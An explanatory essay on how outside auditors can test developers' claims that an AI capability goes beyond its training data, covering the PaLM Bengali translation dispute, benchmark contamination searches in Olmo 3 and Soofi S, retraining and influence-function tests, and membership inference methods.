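# Third-party access to training data for checking claims that an AI capability is new

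## What a claim of novel generalization says and what would test it

Developers train a large language model by adjusting a neural network until it predicts an enormous amount of text well. The model's abilities come largely from this training data. Yet developers regularly announce abilities that seem to go further, such as solving problems that were not in the training data, picking up a skill nobody taught the model, or proving a theorem nobody had proved. A novelty claim is a developer's statement that a capability or result goes beyond what the training data contained. Researchers call the ability to go beyond the data generalization.

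A novelty claim is partly about the model's behaviour, which anyone who can use the model can check, and partly about its training data. Third parties, meaning auditors, evaluators, regulators and researchers who do not work for the developer, can rarely see that data, so they must take this part of the claim on trust or find an indirect way to check it. One case from 2022 and 2023 is unusually well documented because people with access to the data later examined it.

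### Google's Bengali claim

On 16 April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a segment on Google's AI work. In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), correspondent Scott Pelley says that one Google program adapted on its own after a prompt in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, then says that after very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali".

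The program was PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that PaLM's training data did include Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported that Google's paper on the model gave the share as 0.026%. The dataset had 780 billion tokens, or word pieces, so if the share counts tokens, about 200 million of them were Bengali. A Google spokesperson, Jason Post, replied that the company had never denied training on Bengali. He said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages and had picked up by itself how to translate between them and answer questions.

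Google's chief executive had earlier made a stronger claim than Post and a more careful one than Pelley. In a keynote address in May 2022, Pichai (2022) told developers that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Parallel sentences are sentences paired with their translations. No outsider could check this claim, because a table of languages and percentages doesn't show how many sentences appear alongside their translations.

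The check came a month after the broadcast, when Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) reported a search of PaLM's training data in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. Cherry and Foster worked at Google. They first used a language tagger to find passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages. In each passage, they turned every sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and matched sentences across the two languages whose vectors were close together. They then filtered out bad matches by length and language. The search found more than 30 million translation pairs. For Bengali, it found 64,012 mixed passages, of which 16,138 contained at least one translation, and 43,046 sentence pairs in all. Some of those pairs will be false because automatic mining makes mistakes, but the total is still far above zero.

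The presence of translation pairs in the training data doesn't show that they caused the model's ability to translate. To test whether they mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM, once on a sample of the full mixture and once with the translation passages swapped for other bilingual text. Those passages made up only 0.5% of the training examples. For French, German, Spanish and Italian, removing them lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's score for translation into English, with no example translations in the prompt, from 12.5 to 5.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. At 8 billion parameters, the score fell by only 1.8 points, from 24.0 to 22.2. For the low-resource languages, which include Bengali, the smaller model scored 0.3 either way, meaning it could not translate at all, and the larger one fell from 2.6 to 2.0. The experiment therefore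 provides almost no evidence about Bengali in a 540-billion-parameter model. Google's side of the argument also remains possible, since the effect shrank as the model grew, and a large enough model may be able to learn translation from weaker hints in its training data.

Access to the data also showed that earlier tests had understated what PaLM could do. The researchers noticed that translations in the corpus often came with a label in the target language ("Français:" where testers had been writing "French:"). Prompts in that style raised the full model's scores for translating out of English by an average of 14 points on chrF, a character-based measure.

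The television version of the claim was false, and Mitchell needed only Google's published documentation to refute it. Pichai's version was also false, but refuting it took people who could run code over the corpus. Post's version, that nobody at Google had set out to teach PaLM to translate, is more or less true, but it describes the developer's intentions and reveals little about what was in the training data. Pichai may not have known that his version was false. AIwire (2023) reported that Mitchell also accused Google of choosing to stay ignorant of the full scope of its training data, and it is quite possible that in May 2022 nobody had counted the relevant text.

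### Three kinds of novelty claim

Pelley, Pichai and Post each claimed that a different thing was missing. Novelty claims in general vary in this way, so it helps to sort them by what would have to be missing from the data for them to be true.

A score claim holds that a model did well on test items it had not seen. When Anthropic reports a "striking leap in scores" over the previous model in the document accompanying Claude Mythos Preview, readers will take the leap as a gain in skill. That reading holds only if the training data contains none of the test items, their answers, or their semantic duplicates, which are items worded differently from a test item but close enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the test item. Train-test overlap is the extent to which test material also appears in the training data, and contamination is overlap that can raise a score without the skill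 the test is meant to measure. If the developer wants the score to stand for a broad ability, the data must also contain no practice material modelled on the benchmark. A model trained on such material may do well on unseen items from that benchmark but no better on related ones, which is called shallow generalization. A third party can test a score claim by searching the data for the items or by writing new items.

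A skill claim holds that an ability turned up without training for it, as was claimed of PaLM's Bengali. A more recent example is Claude Mythos Preview. According to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks, and its security skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. For such a claim to hold, the training data must contain no demonstrations of the skill, including ones nobody put there on purpose. This is hard to achieve because public code is full of security patches, many with a note on the vulnerability they fix, and a model that learns from code can learn from those. "Not trained on security tasks" may still be true of what the developer set out to do, just as "not trained to translate" was true of PaLM. The decisive test would be to remove the demonstrations,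 train the model again and see whether the skill remains. That would take a lot of computing power. The 8-billion-parameter runs in the PaLM study each took 512 of Google's specialised chips for five days, for a model less than a sixtieth of PaLM's size.

A result claim is a claim that the model produced something nobody had before, such as a proof of an open conjecture. For the claim to be true, the proof has to be missing from the training data in every form, including under another name, in another branch of mathematics, in another language, or as a sketch in a forum comment. If the developer also claims that the model invented the method, the method has to be missing too. Checking that the proof is correct, even by computer, doesn't show that it is new, because a copied proof can also be correct.

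Result claims also conflate being new to the model with being new to the world. If a theorem's proof was published in an obscure journal that never reached the training set, a model that proves the theorem has generalized but has not made a discovery. A theorem can also be absent from the published literature but present in the training data, for example if a mathematician pasted an unpublished draft into a chat window and the developer trained on the chat. A journal search can find the published proof, but someone has to examine the developer's data to find the draft.

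### Where the material gets in

Developers train in stages, and relevant material can enter at each of them.

- Pretraining text is the bulk collection from which the model first learns. PaLM's was half social media conversations, with web pages, books, code, Wikipedia and news making up the rest. Nobody reads such a collection through, which is how millions of translations could sit in it unnoticed.
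- Fine-tuning examples come later and in far smaller numbers. Contractors write some of them and other models generate some. Synthetic examples can carry test material at second hand, if the model that wrote them had learned it.
- In reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. A task can be a near copy of a test problem even though no document anywhere contains a written solution, so the place to look is the task set and the grader.
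- User conversations can become training data if the developer uses them that way. Evaluators are users too, and they type in their test questions.
- Search tools at the time of answering are not training data at all. They can defeat a novelty claim all the same, since a model that looks up the answer has not worked it out. The evidence lies in the logs of the session.

Finding no test questions in the data from one training stage does not rule them out at other stages. A developer may truthfully report that it decontaminated the pretraining text by removing a benchmark, while a contractor's fine-tuning set contains reworded versions of the same questions. An investigator therefore needs both the data and its provenance, which is the record of where the data came from, how the developer processed it and at which stage it was used.

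### Degrees of absence

Even with full access to the training data, whether something was in it rarely has a yes-or-no answer. One small test question, for example, is how many ways there are to put 5 identical balls into 3 different boxes. The standard method is to draw the balls as five stars in a row and mark the boundaries between boxes with two bars. Each arrangement of the seven symbols is one way of filling the boxes, so the answer is the number of ways to choose 2 of the 7 places for the bars, which is 21.

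If the training data contained that question word for word, with its answer, the model could have recited the answer. The data might instead contain a semantic duplicate, such as this question: a bakery sells three kinds of bun, so how many different bags of five buns can a customer buy? The answer is again 21 for the same reason, but the two questions share so few words that a search for shared phrases would miss the match. A less similar case is a problem that asks for the number of ways to write 10 as an ordered sum of four whole numbers, zero allowed. The method is the same, with ten stars and three bars, but the answer is 286, and the model has to recognize that the method carries over. The least similar case is a textbook chapter on counting that never mentions stars and bars.

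How closely training material must resemble a test question to undermine a claim of novelty depends on what the developer claimed. Most people would say that the verbatim copy and the bakery example spoil the question as a test item, and that the textbook chapter does not. They will disagree about the sum of four numbers. A pupil who had practised on that sum and then solved the ball problem would get full marks, and nobody would call it cheating. But if a developer had announced that its model invented the stars-and-bars method, that one worked example would refute the claim.

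The 43,046 translation pairs in PaLM's training data likewise need not include any sentence from the test set used to score its translations. A score claim about Bengali could therefore be sound while the skill claim, that the model had never seen a translation, was plainly wrong. In the BuzzFeed News report, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. An auditor would need an answer to know what to search for.

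### What outsiders can see

The usual terms for access come from software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) adapted them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and added outside-the-box access, the category that matters most for novelty claims.

| Access | What the third party gets | Use against a novelty claim |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs, nothing more | Trying new test items; guessing at the data from behaviour |
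| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Better-informed guesses about the data |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, that is, the whole model | Studying how the model reaches an answer |
| Outside-the-box | Material around the model: training data, code, logs, documentation | Searching the data itself |

White-box access to a model does not include its training data, and someone who has all of the model's parameters still cannot read off the text it was trained on. Casper and colleagues' table of audit techniques lists evaluations of data as possible only with outside-the-box access.

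While lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act in 2021, Google said that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google has a point about performance alone, since testers can learn whether a model translates Bengali by having it translate some. But an answer the model recalled can be identical to one it worked out, and a novelty claim depends on which it did.

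*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what access third parties had at the start of 2026. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training. In the deepest pilots the authors knew of, outsiders could query the model, including variants with fewer safeguards, and see its written reasoning. They also got limited internal documentation, one staff interview and some private assurances from the company. Assessments seldom lasted more than a few weeks. Companies often declined to promise not to train on the evaluators' questions, so one outside test can contaminate the next.

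Brundage and colleagues want audits that rest on deep access to non-public information. Their concern is safety and security, so using these audits to check novelty claims would extend their proposal. They say one reason verification is scarce is that companies have mostly not made claims specific enough to verify, which Bender would recognise.

"Access to training data" can mean different levels of disclosure, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three. A minimal disclosure names excluded sources and the subjects that fine-tuning covered. A substantial one adds proportions, chiefly of material with dangerous uses. A comprehensive one gives the full composition by category and language, explains how the developer filtered the data and generated synthetic text, and lets evaluators run controlled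 queries on the datasets. For PaLM, the composition by language would have been enough to correct *60 Minutes*, but an outsider would have needed the queries to find the Bengali sentence pairs.

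## Searching the training data for the test material

An auditor who can query the training data, whether on a copy or on the developer's own machines, can search it directly for items that match the test items. The auditor then tries to establish whether those matches affected the score. Developers do a version of this search when they decontaminate, though few publish what they find, and an auditor will probably start with the same tools.

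### Matching strings

The standard tool looks for shared runs of words. An n-gram is a run of *n* words in a row. To check a test question by 13-grams, the auditor puts it in lower case, strips the punctuation, cuts it into every possible run of 13 words, and flags any training document that contains one of them. Take a fuller version of the question about balls and boxes:

*How many ways are there to put 5 identical balls into 3 different boxes if some boxes may stay empty?*

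The question has 20 words and therefore 8 runs of 13, the first from "how" to "different" and the last from "5" to "empty". A forum post that copies the question exactly matches all 8. But "identical" is in all 8 runs, so if the post replaces it with "indistinguishable", no run matches and the search misses the post.

OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3 and a 50-character match for GPT-4. The GPT-4 method ignores spaces and symbols, and the ball question has 81 characters counted that way. After the same one-word change, the longest unchanged stretch runs from "balls" to "empty" and has 47 characters, three short of a match. Longer questions are harder to disguise, because avoiding a 13-gram match requires changing at least one word in every 13. A real paraphrase does that anyway, and neither method would connect the bakery question with the ball question.

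Developers mostly rely on methods of this kind. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the documentation of nine model releases and found that every method the developers named worked on strings, with *n* from 10 to 20. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned matching by meaning, and it gave no details.

String search takes little computation, even on enormous collections. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the full training data of the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes along with the models. The tool uses an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary. Each look halves what is left to search, so about 42 looks are enough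 for 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace starts from the model's answer instead of the test question. It finds stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the long ones made of uncommon words, and shows the documents that contain them. For an answer of average length, this takes about 4.5 seconds on a machine with no graphics processors.

In one example, OLMo solves a combinatorics problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace finds one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, verbatim in the training data. That step could come from many exercises, so the match hardly shows that the model had seen the problem. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an output. The tool can also miss matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace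 on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, and on snippets longer than 15 tokens the tool often failed to rank the true source first.

Exact-match rates also depend heavily on which copy of the web a developer used. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes these rates for open collections, including several 2025 editions of Common Crawl, a regular download of much of the web. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rate was 0.7% in edition 18, 74.2% in edition 21 and 7.3% in edition 26. Presumably edition 21 picked up a copy of the test that the others missed. An auditor who knows only that a model was trained on Common Crawl therefore knows very little about whether its training data included the test.

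### Matching meanings

MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, looks clean by exact matching. No more than 1.8% of its items appeared in any of the eight collections covered by Infini-gram mini. Spiesberger and colleagues found far more matches when they searched by meaning, although they searched a different collection.

For this kind of search, the auditor uses an embedding model to turn every test item and every chunk of training text into a vector. The Google researchers did this with sentences when they mined PaLM's data for translations. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. To compare two vectors, the auditor multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each test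 item, the auditor then ranks the training chunks by similarity and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

High similarity means only that two texts are about similar things. The ball question will closely match many other puzzles about balls and boxes that need a different method. Someone therefore has to read the top matches, but there are far too many for people to read, so a language model reads most of them. People label a sample by hand to measure how often the model is wrong.

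Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in Ai2's open series, for items from four benchmarks: MBPP, CodeForces (competitive programming problems), ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) and MuSR, from which they used 250 murder mysteries. They embedded a random 1% of the pretraining text and all of the data from the later training stages, about 260 GB by their account. For each programming problem and each of five datasets, they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of the data. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, then re-examined the pairs Flash had flagged.

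Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate in the data, and so did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The researchers found none for MuSR. One MBPP exercise, for example, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of any unbroken run in a list of integers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first task is a special case of the second, but they share almost no wording.

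The researchers then rebuilt several published decontamination methods and ran them over the confirmed pairs.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

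No single method removed more than about 6.5%. Ai2 had already decontaminated the data and may have taken out the easiest matches, so the percentages apply to text that string filters had already processed and may understate what the methods would catch in raw text.

The reliability of the duplicates depends on the judge. On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the first judge recognized at least 96% of those that set the same task. It missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. It also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, but this doesn't quite follow, because a problem counts as contaminated if even one of its 100 matches is judged a duplicate. On MBPP, the first judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of unrelated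 pairs. If its mistakes were independent, it would make at least one in about 99% of batches of 100 unrelated pairs (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). The second judge was meant to catch these false positives.

The conclusion for MBPP is safe despite the judge's error rate. About 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates, far more than that error rate could produce, and the closest match was a duplicate for 90% of the problems. The 76% figure for CodeForces is less certain, because the closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of the problems and the rest were found further down the list of matches. The judge never wrongly flagged an unrelated CodeForces pair, but the researchers had labelled only 23 such pairs.

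The definition of a duplicate is also broad. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm, while 15% were nearly word for word the same. Whether a shared algorithm alone spoils the test item is open to dispute, as it was for the ball question and the sum of four numbers.

The ZebraLogic matches required no such judgement calls. The researchers found at least 49.5% of the benchmark's test puzzles word for word in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage, reinforcement learning. Among puzzles with a grid of 4 by 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. Any string filter comparing that dataset with the benchmark would have caught them. Ai2 had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model and has since fixed the error.

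Ai2 also published scores for each stage, so readers can estimate roughly how much the error mattered. Olmo 3 scored 18% after the first stage of fine-tuning, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The researchers found no copies of the puzzles in the second stage's data, so they attributed that stage's gain of about 10 points to better reasoning in general. Copied puzzles can account for at most the last 4.5 points, and perhaps fewer, since reinforcement learning on other puzzles could also have helped.

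### What a full search would cost

Embedding the 260 GB took about two days on eight Nvidia H100s, or 16 GPU-days. If computing time grows in proportion to the data, 100 TB would take about 6,150 GPU-days, or six days on a thousand chips. A developer with tens of thousands of chips could do that, but few outside auditors could. This estimate may be too low, because the dataset sizes in the study's appendix add up to only about 67 GB. If that is what the chips processed, 100 TB would take nearly 24,000 GPU-days.

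An auditor can spend less by embedding all the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data and only sampling the pretraining text. The later-stage data for Olmo 3 came to less than 5 GB and contained the copied ZebraLogic puzzles. But a 1% sample of the pretraining text has a 99% chance of missing a document that occurs there only once. An auditor can use such a sample to show that duplicates of beginners' exercises are common, but it is almost useless for showing that a particular proof is absent.

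### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

Outsiders can sometimes search training data without a large budget or an appointed auditor. In July 2026, a German consortium coordinated by the KI Bundesverband, the national AI association, released Soofi S, a German-English model with 31.6 billion parameters, and published much of its training data. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the model scored 9.6 points higher than an Nvidia model of identical design on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. People outside the project then read through the data and found reworded GPQA questions in English and in machine-translated German.

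By 24 July the consortium had confirmed the finding and revised its technical report. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, explain that one dataset in the mixture was supposed to hold reworded practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks. Their software selected these questions by the label "train". GPQA has no practice questions, but Hugging Face, the hosting site, gives any undivided dataset that label by default, so the software took the whole test. Three more benchmarks entered the dataset the same way, but the consortium had not reported scores on any of them.

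The consortium withdrew its GPQA scores, recalculated the averages for every model in its comparison and released a corrected dataset. It now selects data from a list based on each benchmark's original publication, and it screens its training mixtures for n-gram overlap with its tests. The list would have prevented this accident, but the n-gram screen probably wouldn't have, because the questions were paraphrases.

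The developers had tracked the GPQA-Diamond score throughout the later part of training and noticed nothing. It rose from 32.3 to 43.4 without a jump, while the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose by 18.3 points, so the scores alone gave no reason for suspicion. A participant from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS told The Decoder that the episode shows the open approach working, which seems right. But the open approach also means that the known cases of contamination come disproportionately from developers who publish their data. Spiesberger and colleagues make the same point about Olmo 3 and call it a perverse incentive against transparency.

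Ellamind, one of the companies in the consortium, ran a separate evaluation on test data it had withheld and confirmed the model's results. This is useful evidence, but it was not a third-party check because some of Ellamind's staff co-wrote the technical report.

The correction also leaves in place the material that was included on purpose. The consortium openly says that it trained Soofi S on reworded practice questions from standard benchmarks. Such material can produce shallow generalization even when the data contains none of the test questions. The programming scores may show a trace of this. Soofi S beats its Nvidia twin by 1.6 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MBPP, but trails it by 7.1 on LBPP, a benchmark that Droste and colleagues describe as contamination-aware. However, one benchmark is weak evidence, and LBPP may just suit the Nvidia model better.

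### Whether the overlap explains the score

A model that saw a question in training might have been able to answer it anyway, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether semantic duplicates can raise scores. They split benchmarks in half, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves.

The effect was largest for the murder mysteries, where accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on retold mysteries with altered plot details helped as much as training on exact copies, and accuracy rose as much on the half of the mysteries the model had not trained on as on the other half. The score stayed flat on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, which is consistent with shallow generalization. But the model scored 28% on it, and guessing would give about 24%, so the benchmark may have been too hard for the model to show any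 improvement.

Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one set lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Duplicates of MBPP exercises raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7 points, but they also raised the HumanEval score from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program than shallow generalization. Fine-tuning on texts that were similar to the test items but not duplicates did not produce comparable gains on any benchmark, so subject matter alone does not explain the effect.

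In those experiments the model trained almost entirely on duplicates. To get closer to real conditions, the researchers mixed duplicates of 125 mysteries into ordinary fine-tuning data, at 4 duplicates of each mystery per 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen mysteries was 10 to 11 points higher than for models trained without the duplicates. The result was the same for Olmo 3 and for two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

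However, the rate of 4 in 10,000 came from MBPP, whose simple exercises appear in many places, and the real data held no duplicates of the mysteries. Duplicating all 125 at once also made them 5% of the mixture. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The experiment shows that a few hundred duplicates can inflate a score, at least in small models, but it doesn't measure how much contamination has inflated any published score.

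To check whether contamination raised a particular model's score, an auditor can begin by comparing its scores on the overlapping items and the clean ones. A much higher score on the overlapping items may be due to contamination, but those items may also be easier. In the Olmo 3 data, easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so even a model with no contamination would show a gap. The comparison can also miss the effect of contamination. After training on exact copies of half of the mysteries, the model scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the rest. An auditor would conclude from the 0.6-point difference that contamination hardly mattered, when it had added more than 20 points. For MBPP, the comparison isn't possible because no clean items are left.

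### Retraining without the items

A more direct test is to remove the items from the training data, retrain the model and see what changes. Briakou and colleagues did this for the translations in PaLM's training data, using much smaller models. Retraining a full-size model is rarely practical. Training Soofi S took about 253,000 GPU-hours. The reworded questions entered only in the second phase, which covered about a quarter of the tokens, so someone with a copy of the model from just before that phase could repeat the rest of the training in roughly 62,000 GPU-hours. Retraining small models can also take a lot of computing time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, reports about 5,700 GPU-hours for the retraining that checked its results.

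One retrained model may not be enough, because two models trained on identical data can score differently by chance. To detect a difference of two or three points, an auditor needs several training runs with the test items in the training data and several without them.

If a model still acquires a skill after demonstrations of it are removed from the training data, that supports the developer's claim that the model can learn the skill without them. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed every sentence with a construction like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training data. The model learned to handle the construction anyway, apparently from related phrases that were still there, so it would be wrong to claim that it learned the construction from nothing.

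### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if an item were removed from its training data, without retraining the model. For example, a model with one adjustable number, which training sets to the mean of the data, would learn 5 from the data 2, 4 and 9. Retraining without the 9 would give 3, a shift of −2. If the loss (the error that training reduces) is half the squared distance from each data point, its slope for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and its curvature is 1. The influence function divides the slope by the curvature and by the number of items, which gives −1.33. This estimate is off by a third because removing one item in three is a big change. With 300 items, it would be almost exact.

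For a language model, the influence of a training item *z* on a test item *z′* is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(*z*) is the list of slopes of the loss on *z*, one for each parameter, and H, the Hessian, is a table of the curvatures of the average training loss. The product H⁻¹∇L(*z*) gives the direction the parameters would move if *z* were missing, and ∇L(*z′*) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test item. A high score means removing *z* should make the model worse at *z′*. An auditor needs the model's weights as well as the data to calculate the score.

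The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so everyone uses approximations. The formula also assumes that training has run until the loss can go no lower, but developers usually stop well before that.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations of influence functions on cases where they knew which training sentences mattered. They removed all sentences with a certain grammatical feature, or all those stating a certain fact, from a body of text. They trained one model on the full text and another on the remaining text to confirm that the first model had learned the feature or fact from the removed sentences. Then they checked whether influence functions gave those sentences high scores. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the feature or fact itself. The results varied with the approximation, the size of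 the model and what was removed.

All their models were small, on the scale of GPT-2 from 2019. They also review earlier results, including those of Ruis and colleagues (2025), who applied influence functions to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that their method was worse at finding such documents than an ordinary keyword search. An auditor can use influence scores to choose which documents to read or which items to remove in a retraining test, but a low score is poor evidence that an item didn't matter.

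### Present in the data but not needed

Even a perfect measure of influence might show that no single item matters. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes work by Zheng Dai and David Gifford on image-generating diffusion models. They built each model from many small parts and trained each part on a different subset of the images. To see what the model would have produced without a particular image, they switched off the parts that had trained on it. This method gives an exact answer without retraining.

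They trained 24 of these models on between 256 and more than 160,000 images. They then measured how much each generated picture could change if any one piece of the training data were missing. The largest possible change shrank as the training set grew, a pattern they call attribution decay. With enough data, they could often remove any single image, or everything by one artist, and get essentially the same picture. To check whether the models' unusual design caused this, they also trained 1,282 separate models at small scale and found the same pattern. Whether it holds for language models is an open question.

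If the training data contains 40 versions of a test question, an auditor could remove one, retrain the model and see no change in the answer because the other 39 remain. Dai holds that an output shouldn't be attributed to a piece of data whose removal makes no difference. That is reasonable when deciding whether to credit or pay a particular artist, but a novelty claim is about everything in the data that could have taught the model the answer.

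Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asks whether a model could still produce something like David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* if the training set contained none of his work. Dai called such scenarios speculative, but said that a model could do it if the data still held traces of the painting, such as parodies or glimpses of it in other pictures. Nobody would call the result a new idea, even though the model had not been trained on Hockney's own painting.

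To test a novelty claim, the auditor has to find all the duplicates of the test material and remove them together. If the search misses some and the model still succeeds, the developer will say that the model generalized, and the auditor will not be able to tell whether it did or whether it relied on the remaining duplicates.

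## Inferring from the model what it was trained on

Most outsiders cannot search a developer's training data, but they can often query the model, and training leaves traces in how it responds. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Researchers developed it to find out whether models leak private records, so they call its methods attacks. Copyright holders and people who check benchmarks for contamination have since taken an interest in it.

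Tests of whether a model was trained on a text usually measure the model's loss on that text. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens that follow in the training text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens, so text that the model predicts well has a low loss. If a model has an unusually low loss on a test question, it may have trained on the question.

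A low loss may also mean only that the question is easy to predict. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on half of a set of 50,000 pictures, then guessed from the loss which pictures it had trained on. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which should have been the surest cases, only 48% came from the training data.

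### The test and its two error rates

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, describe membership inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose a developer has collected a dataset that includes an item *x*, and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete *x* before training. The null hypothesis is that the model *f* trained on D₀, the dataset without *x*. The alternative is that it trained on D₁, the dataset with *x*. The auditor calculates some statistic T(*f*, *x*), such as the loss, and rejects the null hypothesis if the result falls in a range S chosen beforehand. The test has two rates:

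False positive rate = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is trained on D₀

True positive rate = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is trained on D₁

The false positive rate is the probability that the test flags the item when the developer left it out of the training data, and the true positive rate is the probability that it flags the item when the developer included it. Training is partly random, so both are probabilities over the models that training might have produced. In experiments, researchers usually estimate them across items instead, as the share of non-members and the share of members that the test flags.

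A stricter threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. To compare tests across all thresholds, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Carlini and colleagues object that this average hides whether a test can identify any members reliably. A test that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and is no better than chance on the rest has an AUC of about 0.5, yet its few identifications are much stronger evidence than those of a test that is slightly better than chance on everything. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

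### Comparing the model with models trained for the purpose

To separate memorized items from easy ones, an auditor needs to know what loss to expect on this particular item. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, finds out by training other models:

1. The auditor gathers data similar to the developer's, draws many random datasets from it and trains a reference model on each. Half of the datasets contain the item.
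2. The auditor measures every reference model's loss on the item. This gives one group of losses from models that trained on it and another from models that did not.
3. The auditor fits a bell curve to each group, after rescaling the losses if they do not follow one.
4. The auditor measures the target model's loss on the item and divides the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve.

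Suppose the reference models' average loss on an item is 2.8 if they trained on it and 3.0 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.85, the ratio is e^(−0.125) ÷ e^(−1.125), so the observed loss is about 2.7 times as likely if the model trained on the item. This is mild evidence that it did. The auditor flags the item only if the ratio exceeds a threshold that few items outside the training data reach.

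On the picture classifier, with 256 reference models, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training set's members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while a plain loss threshold identified none. The auditor can use the same reference models to test every item, because each model is trained on a different random half of the data. But the auditor still has to train hundreds of models that resemble the target.

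### How much a single reading leaves behind

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters each. When the models were trained for one pass over their data, with about 20 tokens per parameter, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. It peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was only 0.553 for the largest.

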